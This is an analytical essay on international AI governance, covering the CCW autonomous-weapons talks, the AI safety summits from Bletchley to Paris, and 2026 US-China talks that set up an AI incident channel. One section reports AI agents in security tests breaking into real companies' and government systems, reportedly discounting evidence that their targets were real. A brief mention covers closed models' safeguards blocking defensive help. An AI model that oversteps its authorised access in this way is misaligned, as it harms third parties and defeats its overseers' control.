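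A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, gave supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons a date to aim for. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on a binding protocol in 2027 (Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 instead (Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced that it had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were CCW members, they made up more than three-quarters of the 128, enough to start treaty negotiations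 under the voting rule used for landmines.

Because decisions required consensus, supporters of binding rules on AI weapons needed the agreement of Russia and the United States, which both opposed such rules, as did Israel (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday supporters tried a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions, but both were gone by 3.30. Russia had reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation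 was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

After 13 years, members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls this a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

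The consensus rule stopped the majority from going ahead, but it didn't create the disagreement. Consensus can be quick. After Chernobyl, governments used it to adopt two conventions in five months. In 1995 CCW members agreed to ban blinding lasers before the weapons had come into use. As CNAS points out, armies could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up little. Autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers to the countries developing them.

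### Comparing the routes

The table compares one case of each kind, including the nuclear cuts that the American and Soviet presidents announced in 1991.

| | Consensus forum: autonomous weapons | Coalition: landmines | Bilateral deal: Syria | Executive commitments: 1991 nuclear cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13 years to agree to develop rules | 14 months from proposal to signing | 24 days from attack to framework | 47 days from coup to Soviet reply |
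| Participation | 128 states, including the main military powers | 121 signatories at first, without the United States, Russia or China | United States and Russia, with Syria accepting their terms | United States and Soviet Union |
| Verification | Not yet decided | National reports and possible fact-finding missions | International inspectors, who started from Syria's declaration | None |
| Durability | No rules yet | In force since 1999, with recent withdrawals | Declared stocks destroyed, but chemical attacks continued | Most cuts lasted, but reporting stopped |

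These differences in speed make procedure look more important than it is. Governments choose a quick route when they are already close to agreement, and a dispute that stays in a consensus forum for 13 years is probably hard to resolve. The landmine coalition was also fast partly because the countries most likely to object had no vote or decided not to join.

Verification tends to be weaker when governments want a quick result. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. They did this work at a two-day research event, so their categories may be rough. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse. But inspectors who can detect cheating still can't make a government stay in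 an agreement. One of the paper's own examples, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, had intrusive inspections and still ended in 2019.

### A coalition-first treaty for AI

Wan and colleagues want willing states to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons themselves, as states did for cluster munitions. They accept that this treaty wouldn't immediately bind the largest military powers, but they expect its standards to spread. People could make the same proposal for AI safety more broadly.

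Some evidence suggests that standards spread. Maslen and Herby note that two major powers voted against a ban on expanding bullets in 1899 and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war, yet the great majority of states have observed both. The landmine treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which has not joined it. In 2014 Obama promised not to use anti-personnel mines except in Korea. Trump cancelled that policy in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. So American presidents moved towards the treaty's standard in peacetime, but they could drop it whenever they thought they needed the weapon.

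The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon haven't ratified it. Her objection is stronger for advanced AI than for landmines. Dozens of armies used landmines, and each one that stopped made its own battlefields safer whatever the others did. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, and an accident with one of them could harm people anywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in those two countries account for 95% of the risk of a catastrophe. A treaty that every other country joined and obeyed could remove at most 5% of the risk, and less if researchers moved to countries outside the treaty.

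CNAS also finds that agreement is easier when it needs fewer countries. That favours a bilateral deal between the United States and China, which would include the two leading developers from the start. A coalition could sign up a hundred governments without getting either of the two it needs. Australia raised a similar worry in 1997, when it suggested that the landmine treaty might become a "permanent partial solution".

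Countries outside the United States and China have some leverage. The Netherlands makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If they refused to supply anyone who ignored a cap, the cap could matter even without the United States or China. But both rely on American military support, so they are unlikely to use this leverage against American companies.

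A coalition seems better suited to setting testing standards. Its members could require any AI system sold in their markets to pass a common test, which would give American and Chinese companies a reason to comply even if their governments hadn't joined. These rules would have less effect on systems that companies use internally and never sell.

Members could also put several duties in one treaty and have them start at different times. Testing and incident warnings could begin once a few states had ratified, while a cap on development would take effect only after both the United States and China had joined. Either country could therefore block the cap indefinitely, as holdouts have blocked the nuclear test ban. The treaty would still give the two governments a text to start from if they became willing, though they would probably want to change one they hadn't helped to write.

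## The first AI window: from ChatGPT to the Paris summit

Governments have already had one policy window for AI safety coordination. It opened on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had closed by the end of an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In those 26 months, governments issued several declarations, founded institutes to test AI systems and held one round of US-Chinese talks on AI risk. They did not agree on a treaty to limit the most dangerous systems.

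### How ChatGPT raised the problem

The window opened because ChatGPT showed what AI could do, not because of an accident. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that within four months of its release, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and OpenAI had released a more powerful model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training anything stronger than that model for at least six months. In May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

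Schiff found that US government documents had hardly mentioned earlier warnings of this kind. The new warnings came from people who were building the systems, so officials found them harder to dismiss. But Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, notes that the window opened before models had most of the harmful capabilities, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping their users' control. The danger was still a forecast, and governments had nothing they could measure in the way the Swedes had measured Chernobyl's radiation.

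ChatGPT gave governments a reason to compete in AI as well as a reason to limit it, because it convinced them and companies that AI was worth a great deal of money. Google's managers declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023.

### Which proposals were ready, and who took them up

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, with functions ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Also in 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed four new bodies, one each to establish scientific positions, set standards, widen access to AI and reduce its risks. Other scholars wanted to copy the UN's climate science panel, the IAEA or the physics laboratory CERN.

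These were mostly designs for organisations. Governments had no agreed technical guidelines on severe AI risks that negotiators could quickly turn into a treaty. In 1986, negotiators had turned the IAEA's guidelines into two conventions within weeks.

Japan, Britain and the United States did the most to take up the problem. Japan held the presidency of the G7, a group of large democracies, in 2023 and started talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's AI adviser, as saying that the code "built heavily upon" promises American companies had already made to the White House. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak came closest to being what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur. His government put £100 million into an AI taskforce early in 2023, and he then invited other governments, including China's, to a summit at Bletchley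 Park.

### What governments and companies agreed

The Bletchley summit began on 1 November 2023, 336 days after ChatGPT's release. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together, to develop their own policies and to meet again in 2024. Most of these promises had qualifications such as "as appropriate".

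A smaller group without China met the next day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group's members planned to build their own capacity to test AI models and to share the results where it was safe. The companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States launched its own that month.

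The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced stronger written commitments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, promised to publish frameworks that define the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes their promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

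Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, less than nine months away. China attended, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

| Date | Result | Who took part | Legal force |
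|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Political statement |
| 2 November 2023 | Plan for testing new models | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Chair's statement of what participants planned |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI risk | United States and China | None, only an exchange of views |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Voluntary promises |
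| 21 May 2024 | Seoul statement on safety science | 10 countries and the EU | Statement of intent |
| 22 May 2024 | Promise to develop shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Political statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | United States and China | Statement by the two presidents |
| November 2024 | Network of safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Mission statement |

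None of these results was legally binding. The network of institutes grew out of the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which includes monitoring safety incidents only among the steps that governments "may" take. Governments did not create a binding duty to report AI incidents like the one they created for reactor accidents in 1986.

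Governments did adopt binding rules elsewhere. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature that September. Officials had begun work on both before ChatGPT came out.

### The Biden administration's talks with China

Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss AI risks. The meeting took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. The delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

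The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes an exchange of views on how each country manages the risks of AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that Beijing complained about American "restrictions and pressure". Washington was restricting sales of advanced chips to China at the time. The two governments announced no agreement. A week later, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he became president.

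Biden and Xi achieved one specific result before Trump took office. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

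The statement was a bare prohibition, which leaders can adopt quickly. It also required little sacrifice, since the United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. But the presidents left open the hard questions of whether AI may analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response. These questions matter because a person with a few minutes to decide might simply do what the system recommends.

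### From safety to economic opportunity

The American election did most to close the window. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, which had been the basis for much of the government's work on the subject. Kraus describes several motives for the new administration's attitude: it wanted to beat China, it resented European fines on American technology companies, and some Republicans saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship".

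The change was obvious in Paris. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused on investment, with pledges worth more than €100 billion. US Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety and criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI ethics, which China signed. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The summit also produced none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

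Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the G7 had asked developers to test whether their models could copy themselves. Kraus found that the statement on AI and prosperity that the G7's leaders issued in June 2025 never uses the word "safety". In it, the leaders were mainly concerned about the load on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

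Some governments had begun to lose interest before Trump was elected, so his election can't explain all of this. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, France had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the companies making those models should regulate themselves. Kraus links this reversal to Mistral, which had become France's best hope of competing with American companies. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

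Earlier changes help explain why the other governments didn't do what the landmine coalition had done and carry on without Washington. Sunak had lost power in July 2024. France, the next summit host, now cared more about catching up in AI than about slowing it down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to cause record losses in shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. An influential Trump donor called this "AI's Sputnik moment".

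### What is left of the institutes in 2026

The safety institutes continued after the window closed, but most of the wording about safety disappeared. In December 2025 their network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The UK took over as coordinator.

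The network is still active. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, for outside groups that test AI models. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Progress towards a shared testing standard is slow, since this voluntary guidance took about 20 months to produce. China, which has most of the strongest AI developers outside the United States, is not a member.

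The American institute, part of the government standards agency NIST, has changed more than the British one. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies. It is also supposed to assess rivals' AI, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards.

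The US centre, CAISI, had a mixed record in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to evaluate models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

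Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing The Information, that the White House also planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Either way, foreign governments now have less reason to treat its results as independent, which could make it harder for the institutes to settle what caused an international AI incident.

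### Whether the window was too small

Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, argued in December 2024 that the window had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions. He described their results as outright failures and precarious successes. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the largest developers. Biden's executive order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act, but it was unpopular in the countries that mattered most for AI.

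Leicht gives two main reasons. The first is that advocates were trying to regulate systems that didn't exist yet. Companies would face paperwork immediately, while the benefits would come years later and consist of disasters that didn't happen. To justify this, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and officials remembered the worst scenarios and forgot the caveats. When evidence later suggested that existing models gave little help in making biological weapons, he says, the people who had stressed that risk lost credibility.

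The other reason is that people who opposed the advocates' allies came to oppose the advocates too. In Europe, advocates had to defend a huge law with many provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. The bill's opponents kept fighting after its sponsor made large concessions, and Leicht expected them to be better organised next time.

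If the window was "too small", the more likely reason is that governments would accept too little while it was open, not that it was too short. It lasted twenty-six months, about five times as long as governments needed for the two conventions after Chernobyl. At Bletchley, participants suggested giving voluntary promises legal force, requiring developers to prove that some models were safe before release, and letting governments test models early in training. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows that they put off these more ambitious ideas to later summits, even though they saw only a "narrow window" for action. By the Paris summit, the hosts had moved the agenda to other topics.

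Leicht's explanation is less convincing than his description. Nearly all his evidence comes from domestic and EU law, where advocates lobbied hard, but they had much less to do with the events that ended cooperation between states. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Trump won an election in which AI was a minor issue. More restraint from advocates would probably not have changed either. Cruz's remark supports the point about allies, because some American safety work had covered misinformation and bias, but Republicans had other reasons to oppose regulation. The early warnings also did not make officials ignore later ones, since governments returned to the subject in 2026.

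Leicht thinks advocates should have put more effort into the institutes, which gave governments expertise and met little organised opposition. Two years later, this looks right about Britain. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests that such bodies can survive a change in the political mood because even a government that cares only about growth or national security wants to know what new AI systems can do. That interest does not fully protect them. The American institute survived too, but a new administration could change its purpose and leave it short of money because Congress had never secured it in law.

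The opposite view is that advocates should have asked for more while they had the chance. Leicht accepts that anyone who thought this was the only window should have gone "more all in". The AI Act is the best evidence for this position. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so when ChatGPT alarmed politicians there was already a bill to amend, and rules for the most capable models survived French, German and Italian opposition. By contrast, ministers accepted the idea of risk thresholds in May 2024, when Biden was still in office, but had no text to adopt. If experts had prepared one, ministers could have approved it in Seoul.

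Better drafting could not have saved every proposal. Although the Biden administration was far more willing to cooperate than its successor, it sought to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe's treaty, so it would hardly have accepted an international cap on what those companies could build. The realistic missed opportunities were smaller agreements, such as the shared thresholds or a duty to warn other governments about serious AI incidents. Neither would have required companies to stop anything, and China had already accepted at Bletchley that the risks were international. An agreement on incident warnings might have been more useful than another declaration, because officials could have started using it before the American election.

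## The opening of 2026

A second window for AI safety coordination began to open fourteen months after the Paris summit, and it is still open in early December 2026. It has already produced one of the smaller agreements that governments missed during the first window. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

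### From a hacking model to the Beijing summit

In April the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but held it back from general release because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

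This changed the problem stream, because governments now had an existing capability to worry about, not just a forecast. But Mythos Preview hadn't hurt anyone, and it also gave governments a reason to race by showing that AI was becoming a better weapon.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Afterwards, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

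The window opened in April if Mythos Preview led the leaders to discuss AI, and in mid-May if it didn't. No public evidence settles this, and for months people had expected the summit to cover technology. The choice of date affects the argument about what caused the window to open, but it moves the opening by only about a month.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

Over the summer and autumn, AI companies disclosed that their agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Its models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that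 their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other companies had similar problems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Roytburg mentions in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

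In June an OpenAI model had also entered private parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government didn't hear about the access until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

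The disclosures continued after the September summit. On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

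As focusing events, these incidents were better suited to cooperation than Mythos Preview. They revealed unreliable behaviour more than new power, and the companies said which systems had acted, so nobody had to argue about attribution. But they were weaker in other ways, because the known damage was small and the American companies involved could present much of it as the result of a mistake in their test setup. China could reasonably see the incidents as American failures that Americans should fix, much as other governments had seen Three Mile Island.

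### The alarm before the September summit

Public alarm grew quickly in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest at risks he considered reckless, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was slowing down too. By 14 September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump-Xi summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

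Amodei and Altman took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

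In Kingdon's terms, Amodei and Altman acted as policy entrepreneurs, though their companies had an obvious interest in the result. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing rules the two men favoured. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff's requests for help defending against OpenAI's hack. His staff used an open Chinese model instead. He thought control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself.

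A few days before Xi arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva under Joe Biden, outside those consultations.

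### The September terms

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American terms are in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese terms are the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

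| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
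| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and the text says "AI" |

The two texts are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. The main difference is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of 29 September told American agencies to say "super intelligence" instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order didn't change the legal definition, so the two governments probably mean the same thing for now. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who didn't want to report an incident could later argue that an ordinary AI system fell outside the channel. The United States and Russia had a similar dispute over the meaning of "central storage" after the nuclear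 pledges of 1991.

Both governments also wanted a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, though the Chinese list includes only a plan to conclude it "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but the summit did set up working groups that could keep later disputes from escalating.

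If the window opened in April, agreeing on the channel took about five months, roughly as long as the two conventions after Chernobyl. But those conventions were complete legal texts that defined who had to report what, while the AI channel so far consists of one published sentence.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Before the next meeting, Bessent described a wider agenda than the September terms. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed neither subject.

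Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of a two-day summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said no major operation should be launched without human involvement. The first version could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might require only that a general approve the start of a war.

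The Chinese account is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Xinhua doesn't report an agreement on this or mention military decisions. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

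Bessent may have been describing an understanding that China preferred not to publish, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into an agreement. The American government had already announced a shared commitment on the name "super intelligence" that does not appear in the Chinese texts. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered a much narrower subject, but both governments put it in writing, so it is better evidence of what each side accepted. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the new agreement would work. While Bessent was speaking, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

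BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent's reported remarks include this, and the site mostly summarises other outlets' news, so the article is weak evidence.

Neither government seems to have reported a separate November meeting of the AI dialogue. They may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, officials may have met without announcing it, or the dialogue may have missed its first deadline.

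### What the public record leaves out

The public terms for the channel don't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

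The incidents of 2026 show why these details matter. The Medicare case involved an American company and an Australian victim, so it is unclear whether the United States would have owed China a warning. It is also unclear for the attack on Hugging Face. Even if an incident did affect China, the American government could pass on only what a company had told it, and Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare case.

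Neither government has published a limit on how powerful an AI system may be or a way to check the other's conduct. They have publicly started on the two weakest of the five forms of coordination, which range from talks to verified limits. The Shenzhen understanding might become a prohibition if both governments wrote it down.

### Why Trump agreed to talk

On the morning of 24 September, a few hours before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that his guardrail was the Department of Justice. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy didn't match. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a dialogue and an alert channel don't require any American company to do anything. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the same distinction. Stan quotes him as saying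 that the United States was committed to dialogue but must not "drift toward global governance".

Perry and Uuk thought a nationalist government might accept almost exactly this kind of deal, which makes their prediction one of the better ones in the early literature.

That a promise is cheap doesn't explain why he made it in September, or why it took this form. Four explanations are plausible.

The incidents can't have prompted the talks, since Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May and Anthropic's first disclosure came on 30 July. But they probably help explain why a dialogue that could have been about anything led to a channel for reporting AI incidents, which makes most sense to officials who have just had a summer of them. Further disclosures came in October, but neither government published any improvement to the channel in November, so more alarm did not lead directly to stronger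 terms.

**Summit diplomacy** fits the timing best. Trump and Xi had planned four meetings in 2026, and leaders who meet that often need something to announce each time. According to the American account, each of the first three meetings produced a new item on AI: the dialogue in May, the incident channel in September, and the understanding on military decisions in November. Summit diplomacy does little to explain why AI was on the agenda, unless officials already saw it as a problem.

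**Trade bargaining** explains why the Treasury secretary led the talks for the United States. The first session took place inside the trade consultations, and the same package included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. If Trump had offered China a concession in exchange for cooperation on AI, the obvious one would have been looser controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests. Instead, the Commerce Department tightened those controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Goodwill from the trade talks may have made an AI agreement easier, but there is no sign of a direct exchange.

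The case for **domestic politics** is that voters were worried and an election was near. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended and five weeks before the midterm elections, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord and the channel let Trump say he was dealing with the danger without passing a law or slowing anyone down. But he had agreed to the dialogue in May, before the worst of the alarm. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That analysis came after the election, though, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI.

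The most likely account combines these. Scheduled summits provided the occasion, the trade teams were already meeting, and the incidents made an alert channel the natural thing to offer. Domestic pressure probably mattered more for the accord with the companies than for the deal with China. Almost all the evidence is public statements by people with reasons to present themselves well. Historians could test explanations for the 1991 nuclear cuts against minutes and telephone records, but no comparable records have been published for 2026.

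### Pressures against a stronger agreement

The wish to stay ahead is the greatest obstacle. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he gave preserving American leadership as his reason for not wanting new guardrails. Even Amodei warned, when he announced his company's slowdown, that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because each valued AI for competition.

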